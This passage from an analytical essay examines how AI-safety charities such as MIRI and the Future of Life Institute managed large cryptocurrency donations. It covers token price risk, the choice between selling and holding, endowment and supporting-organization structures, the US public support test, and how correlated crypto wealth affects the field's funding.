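| None | $10 million | 40 months |
| 10% | $9.3 million | 37 months |
| 50% | $6.5 million | 26 months |
| 100% | $3 million | 12 months |

A 70% rise or fall in the token price would change the half-and-half group's runway by 14 months, but the loss would probably matter more than the gain. With 26 months left, a director may stop hiring or refuse to start a three-year project, while a group with 54 months may do nothing differently for a long time. A 70% fall is also hard to recover from, because the price must then rise by 233% to return to where it started.

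The group's position gets riskier if it pays its bills from the cash and sells no tokens. After 20 months the cash is gone and its whole reserve is in tokens. A board that wants to hold half the reserve in tokens has to keep selling some as the group spends its cash.

Holding can still be rational. Suppose the token is equally likely to triple or to fall by 70%. Its expected value is then 65% above today's price, and the half-and-half group ends up with a runway of either 80 months or 26. A group that could do much more with the extra money, and could cut its costs quickly if it lost, might sensibly take that bet, but a group with a fixed staff and few ideas for expansion should not. However, nobody knows the odds for a real token, and a donor's enthusiasm isn't a good way to estimate them.

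Some charities hold donated tokens. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, had $6.1 million in digital assets at the end of 2021, up from $300,587 a year earlier, according to its *2021 Audited Financial Statements* (2022). It also had $9.9 million in cash, so tokens made up 38% of the combined total, and a 70% fall in their value would have cost it 27% of that total. It has a better reason to hold tokens than most charities because it funds Bitcoin developers.

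### MIRI's two gifts in 2021

MIRI sold its 3,001 MKR for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each, before it announced the gift in mid-May 2021. On September 4, 2023, when Ngetich put the price at $1,122, the same tokens would have sold for about $3.4 million, 78% less. MKR had already risen 125% between June and early August, to a peak of around $1,300, which implies a June price of about $580 and a value of about $1.7 million for MIRI's tokens.

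Buterin gave MIRI 1,050 ETH on May 12, 2021, which MIRI valued at $4,378,159, or about $4,170 each. MIRI didn't announce when it sold them, but its accounts narrow down the date. It used to record donated tokens at their value on the day of the gift, less any impairment (a write-down after a serious loss of value). If it had still owned the Ether at the end of 2021, its balance sheet would have shown millions of dollars of crypto.

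MIRI's books showed almost no cryptocurrency at the end of 2021. Its 2021 tax return lists $126,637 of "other securities" at year-end, and MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) lists the same amount of cryptocurrency at the end of 2022. The balance had no net change during 2022, because the $6,712 MIRI got from selling tokens equaled $1,499 of newly donated tokens plus $5,213 in gains. The $126,637 was therefore all the crypto on its books at the end of 2021, so it must have sold the Ether between May 12 and December 31 of that year.

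The sale price is less certain. MIRI reported a net loss of $495,133 on all its asset sales in 2021. If the whole loss came from the Ether, MIRI received about $3.9 million for it, or $3,700 per token. Selling at half the gift-day price would have lost $2.2 million, so MIRI probably didn't sell that low, unless gains on other assets offset most of the loss.

The table shows what the 1,050 ETH would have been worth on later dates. The 2023 price comes from the trades Ngetich describes. The record high is from EconoTimes' *Ether's $1,400 Snapshot Shows a Wide Gap From Its All-Time High* (2026), and the November 2026 price is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum lost 12.26% in a single session to $1,413.95* (2026).

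| Date | Price of Ether | Value of 1,050 ETH | Change since the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2021 | $4,170 | $4.38 million | |
| September 4, 2023 | $1,630 | $1.71 million | −61% |
| August 24, 2025 (record high) | $4,946 | $5.19 million | +19% |
| November 5, 2026 | $2,422 | $2.54 million | −42% |
| December 5, 2026 | $1,328 | $1.39 million | −68% |

In September 2023 the two gifts together would have been worth $5.1 million, about a quarter of their original $20 million. The $14.9 million difference is more than two years of MIRI's spending at its 2023 rate of $7.1 million a year.

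Selling the tokens didn't remove all risk. MIRI puts spare cash into money market funds and shares, and lost $2.1 million on its investments in 2022 before making $1.6 million in 2023. These swings were far smaller than those in token prices.

If MIRI had held the Ether until August 24, 2025, the tokens would have gained only 19% in more than four years, while US shares rose by more than half. To get that gain, MIRI would have had to sell near the record high, which takes forecasting skill that it has no reason to think it has.

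Holding looks much better in the case of another gift. On December 31, 2019, Nikolai Mushegian, who had worked on MakerDAO, gave Carnegie Mellon University 3,200 MKR. CryptoSlate's *Ex MakerDAO partner pledges $4.2m for DeFi research* valued his whole pledge, including later donations, at $4.2 million. The first 3,200 tokens alone would have brought $16.6 million at the price MIRI got in 2021.

Whether selling or holding does better depends on when the gifts were made, and that isn't random. Donors give more after prices have risen, partly for tax reasons, so a study of gifts from boom years will tend to favor selling, while one that starts in a quiet year such as 2019 will favor holding. Neither would show what a board should have done with the information it had. Under UPMIFA, courts must likewise judge a decision by the facts at the time, not by hindsight. MIRI's sale would have been a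 good decision even if MKR had doubled the following week, because it protected several years of salaries from a risk MIRI had no reason to take.

MIRI has kept a few tokens. Its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* lists 979,542 lumens, the token of the Stellar network, with an original value of $126,085. They were worth $196,383 at the end of 2025, or 1.6% of MIRI's financial assets, so even a total loss would have equaled only about nine days of spending. In the same year MIRI received $118,510 in new tokens and sold tokens for $127,659, with a realized loss of only $751, which suggests it usually sells soon after a gift arrives.

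A new US accounting standard has also made changes in the value of held tokens more visible, because it requires charities to report many crypto assets at their current market value. MIRI adopted the standard in 2025, so its accounts for that year include an unrealized loss of $131,059 on its lumens. The older method would have left this loss out because the lumens were still worth more than their original value. A board that holds a large amount of crypto now has to explain such swings to its donors every year.

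### Gift-acceptance policies

A gift-acceptance policy is a charity's written rules on which gifts it takes and what it does with them. For crypto, JD Supra's *Accepting Cryptocurrency and Digital Asset Donations* suggests settling whether the charity will convert tokens immediately and when, if ever, it would hold them. These questions are much easier to answer before a donor offers $15 million.

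Without a policy, a charity may lose the gift. NonProfit PRO's *How to Handle Unusual and Unfamiliar Donations* reports that some nonprofits turned down crypto gifts of $1 million or $2 million because they had no policy, their boards were uncomfortable with the size, or they had doubts about anonymous donors. MIRI's MKR gift was large and unusual, and its donor was publicly anonymous, so a more nervous board might have refused it.

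MIRI accepts various cryptocurrencies but doesn't seem to have published a rule on selling them. In 2024, its *Transparency and Financials* page listed policies on subjects from conflicts of interest to the environment, but none on accepting gifts. MIRI may have an internal rule, and judging by its accounts, it seems to sell donated tokens by default.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, accepts cryptocurrency through the platform Every.org. According to NTI's *A Gift of Cryptocurrency*, the platform automatically sells the tokens and sends NTI the cash. NTI recommends that donors giving $5,000 or more contact it to arrange a manual conversion. NTI never has to store private keys or track prices, and its staff can't be tempted to hold the tokens in the hope of a higher price.

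Ohio State University's *Cryptocurrency Procedures* also rely on outside firms. The Giving Block, a company that processes crypto donations, sells the tokens it can handle. Other tokens go to an intermediary such as America's Charities, which sells them and passes the proceeds, minus a fee, to the university. The donor then gets recognition for that amount.

Tokens donated through an intermediary aren't always sold immediately. Journal of Accountancy's *Cryptocurrency gift strategies for NFP* warns that when a donor gives through a donor-advised fund (an account at another charity from which the donor recommends grants), converting the tokens can take time and their value may change before the money arrives. The final recipient bears that price risk but has no say in the sale. A charity that plans to spend such a gift should wait until it has the dollars.

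Rules that allow holding are less common. The Giving Block's *How to Handle Stock and Crypto Donations* gives reasons for selling and for holding, and leaves the decision to the charity. A sensible rule that allows holding would make selling the default, require a board vote for any exception, and cap tokens at a small share of reserves. MIRI's lumens would fall well under such a cap, but its 2021 gifts would have exceeded it.

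MIRI still faces this choice. It now lists a new anonymous Ethereum investor among its largest donors, with at least $500,000 given in 2026. If that gift was $500,000 of Ether at $3,000 per token and MIRI had kept it, it would have been worth about $221,000 on December 5.

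## Turning a one-time gift into an endowment

An endowment is money that a charity invests so that the returns, or a set share of the fund each year, pay for future work. FLI spent $0.47 million in 2020 and ended 2021 with net assets of $537 million, enough to cover spending at the 2020 level for more than 1,100 years. FLI calls part of Buterin's gift an endowment, but in 2022 it moved nearly all the money out of its accounts, much of it to new charities that its directors run.

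### Who owns the money and who may spend it

In a true endowment, the donor requires the charity to keep the fund for the long term. The charity owns the money, and its board can spend a prudent amount each year but not the whole fund. The charity normally needs the donor's consent or a court order to change the terms.

Funds functioning as an endowment, or quasi-endowments, look like true endowments from outside. The charity invests the money and draws on it slowly, but only because its board has chosen to, and the board can decide at its next meeting to spend everything.

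A time-restricted gift is restricted until a set date rather than permanently. After that date, the charity can treat it like any other money.

The last two forms put the money in another organization. In a donor-advised fund, the money belongs to the charity that runs the account, called the sponsor. The sponsor nearly always follows the giver's recommendations but has the final say. A supporting organization is a separate charity, with its own board, that exists to support a named charity. In a Type II supporting organization, the same people control both charities.

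| Form | Owner | Who decides when to spend | Can they spend it all now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True endowment | The charity | Its board, within the donor's terms | No |
| Funds functioning as an endowment | The charity | Its board | Yes |
| Time-restricted gift | The charity | Its board, after the donor's date | Not before the date |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity | The sponsor, on the giver's advice | Yes |
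| Supporting organization | The supporting organization | Its own board | Usually, if the spending serves the supported charity |

Buterin's gift was unconditional, so it was never a true endowment. In its 2025 accounts, the Future of Life Institute uses the label "held in perpetuity" only for assets with donor restrictions that don't expire, and it had no such assets. On its finances page, the institute more exactly describes the money that covered the gap between its income and spending in 2025 as "funds functioning as an endowment".

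### FLI's accounts after the sale

The figures below come from ProPublica's copies of FLI's tax returns, except for the 2025 row and the Lightcone Foundation's gifts, which come from FLI's accounts. The Lightcone Foundation is a charity that FLI created in 2022. It is not connected to Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs LessWrong.

| Year | Gifts to FLI | Of which from the Lightcone Foundation | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
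|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.48 million | | $0.47 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $4.25 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $21.05 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

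Most of the 2021 expenses were grants. Intellispect lists three, totaling $13.4 million. The largest was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a big sponsor of donor-advised funds.

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lost $150.8 million on its investments and gave away $372.7 million, according to its accounts for that year. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) mentions neither the loss nor the donations. It lists total expenditure of $4.4 million and states that the endowment covered the difference between income and spending.

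### The 2022 investment loss

FLI's loss was 28% of its net assets at the start of the year. It reported $90.0 million as losses on assets it sold, and the other $60.8 million was presumably a fall in the value of assets it hadn't sold. FLI has not published a list of the investments that lost money.

US shares lost about 18% in 2022, including dividends, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost about a third. A portfolio full of technology shares could therefore have suffered the whole loss without holding any crypto.

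Leftover SHIB could also explain the loss, since the $123.9 million of "other assets" on FLI's balance sheet at the end of 2021 may have been unsold tokens. If everything else FLI owned fell by 18%, that would account for about $74 million. The remaining $76 million would be a 62% loss on the "other assets", close to what Ether lost in 2022. But this is only arithmetic, and a mixture of technology shares, hedge funds and a small amount of crypto would fit the numbers equally well.

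### Where the $372.7 million went

The largest grant, $162.6 million, went to establish the Lightcone Foundation. Another $25.0 million went to establish the Future of Life Foundation, which sets up new organizations to steer powerful technologies.

Kindora, a database for people looking for grants, dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' tax returns, which the website Siviq reproduces, show that they received exactly these amounts in 2022.

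That leaves $185.1 million. Grantable counts five FLI grants in 2022, and comparing its yearly totals with Kindora's list identifies the other three. They were $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation, $1.1 million to launch a biodiversity project called Wise Ancestors, and $0.16 million for an AI fellowship program. About $180.9 million still has no named recipient.

FLI has given a partial explanation. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) quotes FLI spokesperson Ben Cumming as saying that the organization had transferred the "vast majority" of the unspent money to a donor-advised fund and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets. He called this a "routine setup for nonprofits managing large resources".

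The missing $180.9 million may therefore be in a donor-advised fund, but FLI's tax return should list a grant to an American sponsor on the same schedule as its grant to the Lightcone Foundation. Neither database shows such a grant, which suggests that both are missing an entry or that the recipient is outside the United States, because charities report foreign grants on a different schedule.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to make grants through a donor-advised fund. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 grants totaling $8.6 million, including $1.9 million to the research group FAR AI and $1.4 million to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. None of the 16 appears in Kindora's list of grants from FLI's tax returns. The report labels each amount as "recommended", the usual term for a request to the fund's sponsor.

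Such grants are hard for outsiders to follow. FLI records an expense only when it puts money into the fund, and the sponsor makes the later grants. So FLI's expenses in a given year can be much higher or lower than the amount its directors steered to other organizations that year.

### The Lightcone Foundation

According to its 2022 return, the Lightcone Foundation is a Type II supporting organization of the Future of Life Foundation. Its four directors that year were Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, who also ran the Future of Life Foundation and sat on the Future of Life Institute's five-member board. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married, and the Lightcone Foundation counted only one of its directors as independent.

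FLI gave the foundation $112.6 million in publicly traded securities and about $50 million in cash. The foundation then put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It ended 2022 with $147.7 million, of which $129.5 million was in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in private companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds.

The foundation classified all its net assets as donor-restricted. It also reported on its tax form that it held no endowment, not even one created by its own board. Both can be right if FLI, as the donor, restricted the money's purpose but not how long it had to last. FLI's board had been free to spend the money on anything charitable. The grant tied it to one mission, though that mission is almost word for word FLI's own.

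The Future of Life Institute (FLI) treats the Lightcone Foundation as its endowment, regardless of what is on the tax form. FLI reported income of "about $625,000" for 2023, but its *Audited Financial Statements* show $4.87 million in gifts. The $4.25 million difference is a gift of investments that matches a grant from the foundation. FLI evidently counted that grant as a withdrawal from its endowment, not as income.

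Kindora also lists a second grant, of $6.5 million, from FLI to the Lightcone Foundation. Grantable's yearly totals are consistent with this grant only if FLI made it in 2023. In that case, about 40% of the $16.3 million FLI spent that year went into its own reserve.

### How long the foundation's money would last

In 2025 the foundation gave FLI $45.2 million, which was over 99% of FLI's revenue. All other donors together gave $36,821. FLI's expenses rose from $17.4 million to $46.2 million in one year. Grants to other charities made up $19.5 million of the increase, and spending on marketing and communications tripled to $5.8 million.

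The best available figure for the foundation's assets is $174.4 million, apparently at the end of 2024. It is the second of four unlabeled amounts on Kindora's page about the foundation. These follow the same order as the labeled amounts on Kindora's page about FLI, where total assets come second. The first amount, $46 million, should be the foundation's giving, and it matches the sum of nine listed grants. Kindora dates those grants to 2026, but FLI's accounts show that it received its two in 2023 and 2024.

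The total is plausible. The foundation needed about $73 million in gains and new gifts over two years to grow from $147.7 million to $174.4 million while giving away $46 million. FLI's second grant provided $6.5 million, and US stocks rose by more than half in that period.

| Yearly payout | With no investment returns | With returns of 5% above inflation |
|---|---|---|
| $45.2 million, the 2025 grant to FLI | 3.9 years | 4.4 years |
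| $8.7 million, 5% of assets | 20 years | Indefinitely |

At the 2025 rate, the money would run out between late 2028 and mid-2029, or sooner if the foundation also kept up its grants to others, which averaged about $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024. A 5% payout would preserve the fund but cover less than a fifth of the $45.2 million FLI received in 2025. To pay that much every year at 5%, the foundation would need $904 million, far more than Buterin's gift was ever worth to FLI.

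If the $180.9 million without a named recipient still exists and FLI's directors can draw on it, the two sums together would last almost eight years without returns. FLI would still be spending about 13% of the total a year, which is much too fast for a permanent endowment.

### The public support test

American law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for another status. Private foundations pay a 1.39% tax on investment income, must pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, and face strict limits on dealings with insiders. They also owe heavy taxes on money they spend on lobbying. FLI spent $180,000 lobbying Congress in 2023, according to Bordelon, so private-foundation status would have interfered with its work.

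Many charities avoid that status by showing that their money comes from the public. They add up their support over five years, counting gifts and investment income but not gains from selling investments. At least a third of the total must be public support, and each donor's gifts count as public only up to 2% of the total. Grants from governments and other publicly supported charities generally count in full. A charity that falls short of a third but reaches 10% can still qualify if it can show that it seeks public support.

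A charity with only one donor can't pass the public support test, however much the donor gives. For example, the Future of Life Foundation's 2022 return, also on Siviq, lists total support of $25,035,877, nearly all of it from FLI. Only $500,718 of that, exactly 2%, counted as public support. The foundation kept its public-charity status because the law exempts new charities from the test for their first five years.

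FLI was too old for that exemption. Its total support from 2017 to 2021 was about $681 million, of which $665.9 million was noncash gifts in 2021, almost all of them Buterin's tokens. Under the cap, $13.6 million of his gift would have counted as public support. Even if every dollar from other donors also counted, public support would have been $26.2 million, or 3.8% of the total. Because the gift made FLI hundreds of times richer, FLI would fail the ordinary test by a wide margin.

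A charity can ask to leave an unusual grant out of the calculation. The donor must have given because of the charity's public character, the amount must be unusual or unexpected, and the gift must be large enough to endanger the charity's status. The IRS also considers whether the donor controls the charity or attached conditions, and whether the charity raised money from the public before the gift. Buterin's gift looks like a good candidate because he had no role in running FLI, set no conditions, and didn't expect the tokens to bring in anything like $500 million.

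But this relief doesn't cover the income the gift later earns. Suppose FLI had excluded Buterin's gift, kept $500 million and earned 2% a year in dividends and interest from 2022. Its total support for 2021 to 2025 would have been about $48 million, of which other donors gave $5.4 million. Public support would have been 11% at most, so FLI would have failed the one-third test. A charity that lives on a large endowment has to keep raising a lot of money from the public or find another way to qualify.

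FLI found another way to avoid private-foundation status. It is a supporting organization of the Future of Life Foundation, a charity it founded in 2022. FLI's 2025 accounts cite section 509(a)(3) of the tax code, the rule for supporting organizations, and Grantable quotes its purpose as "to support the Future of Life Foundation". The Lightcone Foundation relies on the same rule and supports the same charity.

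The timing fits the public support test. A charity that passes for one year keeps its status through the next, so if FLI passed for 2020, it was safe through 2021 and needed a solution for 2022, the year the new charities date from. This is only a plausible reason for the structure. FLI publicly explained it as asset management and has not said that the test played any part. The documents establish FLI's present legal status but not why its board chose it.

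The arrangement depends on the Future of Life Foundation, whose five-year exemption from having to show public support ends with 2026. From 2027 it has to show that support, and grants from supporting organizations are subject to the 2% cap. If it became a private foundation, FLI and the Lightcone Foundation would need a different public charity to support or a different legal basis.

### MIRI's gift with a timetable

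MIRI's largest gift shows how a donor can slow spending without creating an endowment. The anonymous donor's tokens brought in $15.6 million in 2021. Under the donor's terms, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this per year from 2021 through 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

Nobody expected the fund to last forever. At MIRI's 2023 spending of $7.1 million a year, the whole gift would have lasted a little over two years. Under the timetable, it instead covered about a third of the budget for four years and left a larger sum for the fifth. The donor also protected MIRI from a common mistake after a windfall, hiring so many people that the organization has to lay them off when the money runs out.

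The annual limit was a weaker protection than it looks, because MIRI knew more money was coming and could spend its other reserves faster, including the proceeds of Buterin's Ether. The limit could constrain MIRI's total spending only if those reserves ran short.

MIRI's reserves didn't last long enough to end its need for fundraising. The figures in its 2025 audit imply that it had about $12 million in financial assets at the end of that year and spent around $8 million a year, so its assets would last about 18 months. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. By then, all of the 2021 gift had become available.

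FLI's directors chose their own timetable and could change it, as they seem to have done in 2025. MIRI's board had to follow the donor's schedule even if an excellent use for the money had turned up in 2022. The donor could have allowed more flexibility by letting MIRI spend ahead of schedule when a large majority of its board agreed.

### Endow or spend

People who debate whether an AI safety group should build an endowment often confuse the decision to move money out of a risky asset and into the charity's hands with the decision about how fast to spend it. *Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses the first decision, arguing that foundations should obtain their assets early because a major donor's wealth can shrink for any reason, not only fraud. Bankman-Fried had described his giving as pay-as-you-go and said that he wasn't liquid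 enough to fund an endowment. The post's argument is convincing, but a foundation could get the money early and still spend it all within three years.

The second decision depends heavily on when someone expects advanced AI. Let *r* be the yearly investment return above inflation and *h* the chance each year that AI developments make the remaining money useless, for example because the outcome is already settled. If good projects are equally available next year, a dollar kept for a year is worth (1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) times as much as a dollar spent today. With a return of 5%, waiting is better than spending now only if *h* is below about 4.8%.

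If the money has a constant 4.8% chance each year of becoming useless, there is a 50% chance that it will be useless within 14 years. Anyone who expects this to happen sooner should lean toward spending. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within five years, the yearly chance *h* is about 13%, and a dollar kept for a year is worth 91 cents.

Early work can also make later work better, which the formula leaves out. A researcher who got a fellowship in 2022 could be leading a team by 2026, but a fellowship in 2030 may come too late to matter. Similarly, FLI lobbied over the EU's AI Act while officials were still drafting it, an opportunity that money saved for later could not have bought. Tallinn, who helps direct both FLI and the Lightcone Foundation, said in November 2023 that safety research was "not going to be there in time". He expected to keep funding that research, but to focus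 on regulation, educating lawmakers and perhaps hiring lobbyists.

One reason to create an endowment is that a small organization can spend only so much money well at once. FLI had only a handful of staff when the tokens arrived. If it had tried to give away $500 million in 2022, it would probably have funded many weak projects, and other groups would have grown faster than they could train people. If the second $100 million does half as much good as the first, a charity can do more good by saving it for later projects that are as good as the first ones, even when *h* is fairly high.

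Money in reserve is also useful when nobody knows which year will matter most. A charity that has spent everything can't pay for a campaign when a legislature suddenly takes up AI, or rescue good research groups when another funder collapses. If the fund owns shares in companies that profit from AI, it will tend to grow fastest when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when a safety group is likely to need money most. But such a fund could lose heavily in an ordinary market crash, and it would give the charity a financial interest in companies it may want regulated.

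FLI refuses donations from big technology companies and AI developers, and credits Buterin's gift with helping it do so. This independence is an advantage for a group that lobbies against those companies' wishes. But the endowment also means that FLI doesn't have to persuade outsiders that its work is good, as a charity that raises money each year does. It instead needs the approval of a foundation whose directors in 2022 all came from its own board.

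An organization that can't yet spend a windfall well has a good reason to wait while it hires people and finds projects, but that reason weakens every year. It can't justify a permanent 5% payout for someone who expects advanced AI within a decade. On that view, the better plan is to hold most of the money for a short time, build up the ability to use it, and then spend it down quickly.

FLI's spending looks roughly like this, whether or not its board planned it. Its expenses were $16 million to $17 million a year in 2023 and 2024, including the money it apparently moved to its own foundation, and then nearly tripled. The Lightcone Foundation's 2025 grant to FLI was 26% of the foundation's last known assets. If the foundation gave away that share of its remaining assets every year and earned nothing, half the fund would be gone in a little over two years.

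## How crypto prices move the funding of the field

A charity can sell its tokens in an afternoon and no longer worry about their price, but its future gifts may still depend on it. If its main donors all hold Ether, a crash can shrink next year's gifts from all of them at once. Money from donors whose wealth rises and falls together is called correlated funding. The charity can't control its donors' holdings and usually doesn't know how large they are.

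### Why five crypto donors are not five separate donors

Suppose a charity has five donors who each give $200,000 in an average year. The standard deviation of each gift, roughly its typical distance from the average, is $100,000. How much the total varies depends on the correlation *ρ* between the gifts, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. For *n* donors whose gifts each have a standard deviation of *σ*, the variance of the total (its standard deviation squared) is

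*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²

The first term covers each donor's own fluctuations. The second covers the fluctuations that donors share, and it grows much faster with the number of donors because it counts every pair of donors.

| Donors to a $1 million budget | Correlation | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One | | $500,000 |
| Five | 0 | $224,000 |
| Five | 0.5 | $387,000 |
| Five | 0.8 | $458,000 |
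| Fifty, giving $20,000 each | 0.8 | $448,000 |

Five unrelated donors cut the swings by more than half compared with a single donor. If the donors' correlation is 0.8, five donors cut the swings by only 8%, and going from five to fifty barely reduces them further. However many donors the charity finds at that correlation, the standard deviation can't fall below $447,000, which is √*ρ* times that of a single donor.

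The 0.8 is only an illustration. The fortunes of two people who hold only Ether are almost perfectly correlated, but their gifts can be much less so, because one may give every December and the other only after a boom.

### MIRI's fundraisers after the 2017 boom

In 2017, MIRI received $1.01 million in Ether from the anonymous investor in May and $763,970 in Ether from Buterin near the end of its December fundraiser. According to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), that fundraiser raised $2,504,625, twice its highest target, and 66% of the money came as cryptocurrency. A year later the share was about 6%, which MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributes to much lower crypto prices.

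| Fundraiser | Total | Given in crypto | Everything else | Ether at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.50 million | $1.65 million | $0.85 million | About $750 |
| 2018 | $0.95 million | $0.06 million | $0.89 million | About $130 |
| 2019 | $0.60 million | Not published | Not published | About $130 |

Money from other sources rose slightly between 2017 and 2018, so the fall in crypto gifts accounts for the whole decline. The number of donors fell only slightly, from 358 to 348.

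Very few people were responsible for what looks like a clear case of correlated funding. Buterin, two other donors (Christian Calderon and Marius van Voorden) and three professional poker players who matched other people's gifts supplied about 90% of the crypto in 2017. Buterin's gift alone equals about half of the later decline, so the totals would look much the same if he had simply chosen to support something else in 2018. Donors who give in crypto also don't necessarily depend on it. For example, a fall in Ether may not have affected the poker players' main income.

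The fundraiser totals also exclude gifts made at other times of year. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 09/2018* (2018) reports that the charity processed a gift of C$1.33 million (about US$1 million), which it called MIRI's largest to date from an individual. The gift was apparently in crypto, because the briefing then mentions "a second cryptocurrency donation". MIRI's crypto income therefore fell less in 2018 than the fundraiser totals suggest.

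In 2019 MIRI raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists as the first possible cause of the low total that Ether was worth far less than in 2017, and some donors had said they were waiting for a better price. That helps explain why 2019 fell so far short of 2017, but not why it fell about $350,000 short of 2018. Ether ended 2018 and 2019 at about the same price, and only about $57,000 of the 2018 total was crypto.

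MIRI's other explanations fit that second drop better. It had stopped publishing most of its research, which put some donors off. It took part in one matching campaign instead of three, and nobody gave more than $100,000. MIRI had also been telling donors that money was worth more now than later, so some had probably given early.

### Tallinn's pledge

Most donors don't say how their giving depends on prices, but Tallinn, who held most of his wealth in crypto, published a formula. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he made a commitment covering 2020 to 2024. According to his yearly reports, he owed grants each year worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest Ether price. He counts "endpoint grants", meaning grants to organizations that use the money for their own work instead of passing it on.

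In 2022, for example, Ether's lowest price was $993.64, so Jaan Tallinn's pledge of 20,000 times that price came to $19.9 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he gave $23 million (Tallinn, 2023). Ether was at $2,468.03 on January 26 of that year, according to CoinMarketCap's *A Look Back in Time*, and at that price he would have owed $49.4 million.

Using the lowest price makes the promise safe for the donor, because Tallinn could meet it by selling 20,000 Ether on any day of the year. It is less convenient for the recipients, because the amount can only go down during the year and isn't final until December 31.

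The rule also delays the benefit of a boom. Ether rose about fivefold in 2021, but its lowest price came in January, before most of the rise, so Tallinn owed only $14.4 million. He owed more in 2022, when Ether lost about two-thirds of its value, because its lowest price that year was still above the price at the start of 2021.

The table compares the pledge with grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The two columns of grants overlap, and neither is limited to AI safety. The pledge figures come from Tallinn's overviews for each year from 2020 to 2024. The SFF totals up to 2025 are SFF's own figures, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*.

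| Year | Lowest Ether price | Tallinn owed | Tallinn gave | SFF grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $100 | | | $2 million |
| 2020 | About $110 | About $2.1 million | $4.3 million | $5 million |
| 2021 | $718 | $14.4 million | $22 million | $20 million |
| 2022 | $994 | $19.9 million | $23 million | $16 million |
| 2023 | $1,190 | $23.8 million | $44 million | $33 million |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42.0 million | $51 million | $41 million |
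| 2025 | About $1,400 | | | $35 million |
| 2026 | $1,328 by December 5 | | | $63.6 million, main round only |

(Tallinn said only that he had given about twice what he owed in 2020, so the first two figures for that year are inferred from his grants.)

Tallinn gave more than he had committed every year, by between 16% and about 100%. The formula set a minimum, and his giving also depended on how much good work he could find to fund. SFF's process couldn't handle so much money, so in his 2021 overview he mentioned a substantial charitable project that he would probably report later "if ETH price holds", but the price fell.

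### What eight years of grants can show

From 2019 to 2025, SFF's yearly grants and each year's lowest Ether price have a correlation of about 0.95. This is weak evidence that the price drives the grants, because any two things that grew over those years would show a high correlation. The grants could also have grown because AI safety had many more organizations to fund in 2025 than in 2019, and because interest in the subject jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The correlation between the year-to-year changes is about 0.6, and with only six changes, a figure that high could easily arise by chance.

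The correlation also depends on how a year's grants are counted. The rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to $42.3 million for 2023 and $24.0 million for 2024, a fall in a year when the lowest Ether price rose by three-quarters. The fund's own yearly totals rise from $33 million to $41 million. The 2023 announcements include $9.6 million organized by another program, Lightspeed Grants, and the fund's 2024 total evidently includes grants made outside the rounds. Using the sums of the rounds lowers the correlation for 2019 to 2025 from 0.95 to about 0.7.

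Grants fell by a fifth in 2022 while Ether lost about two-thirds of its value, so they clearly didn't follow the price one for one. No round since 2019 has come in below the fund's advance estimate, including the two rounds in 2022. Tallinn seems to have absorbed most of the loss himself, which a donor can do if he gives away only a modest part of his wealth each year. But the data mostly cover this one unusually steady donor, so they can't show how crypto donors in general behave.

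### Prices and giving in 2025 and 2026

Tallinn's formula expired at the end of 2024. For SFF's 2025 round he promised a fixed minimum of $10 million, and SFF then recommended $34.3 million. Ether fell to about $1,400 in April that year, rose to a record $4,946 in August, and by December 5, 2026 was 73% below that peak.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund still had its largest round in 2026. It expects to distribute $63.64 million from the main round, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The total was higher because Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune also funds Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn as a donor. The amounts in the published list add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz, slightly less than the announced total.

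Tallinn's part was therefore almost the same as in 2025. Recipients get about $9 million of it only if they raise matching funds, compared with nearly $10 million the year before. Under his old formula, he would have owed about $28 million for 2025 and at most $26.6 million for 2026, so his giving through SFF was still close to those amounts. We can't yet learn much from his 2026 grants about the effect of the latest crash, because ether lost 45% between November 5 and December 5, and SFF had planned to announce the main round's grants in September.

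### Do AI company shares diversify the field?

Much of the newer money comes from technology and AI companies, through funders such as Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic Ventures and the OpenAI Foundation. A group that has relied on Tallinn would depend less on Ether if it also won grants from them.

The more closely crypto wealth and AI share wealth move together, the less a budget's risk falls when it draws on both. Suppose half of a budget comes from crypto donors and half from holders of AI shares, and each half has a standard deviation of 50%. If the two halves are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the whole budget is 35%. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 43%, and at 0.9 it is 49%, only slightly below the 50% for a budget that relies on crypto alone.

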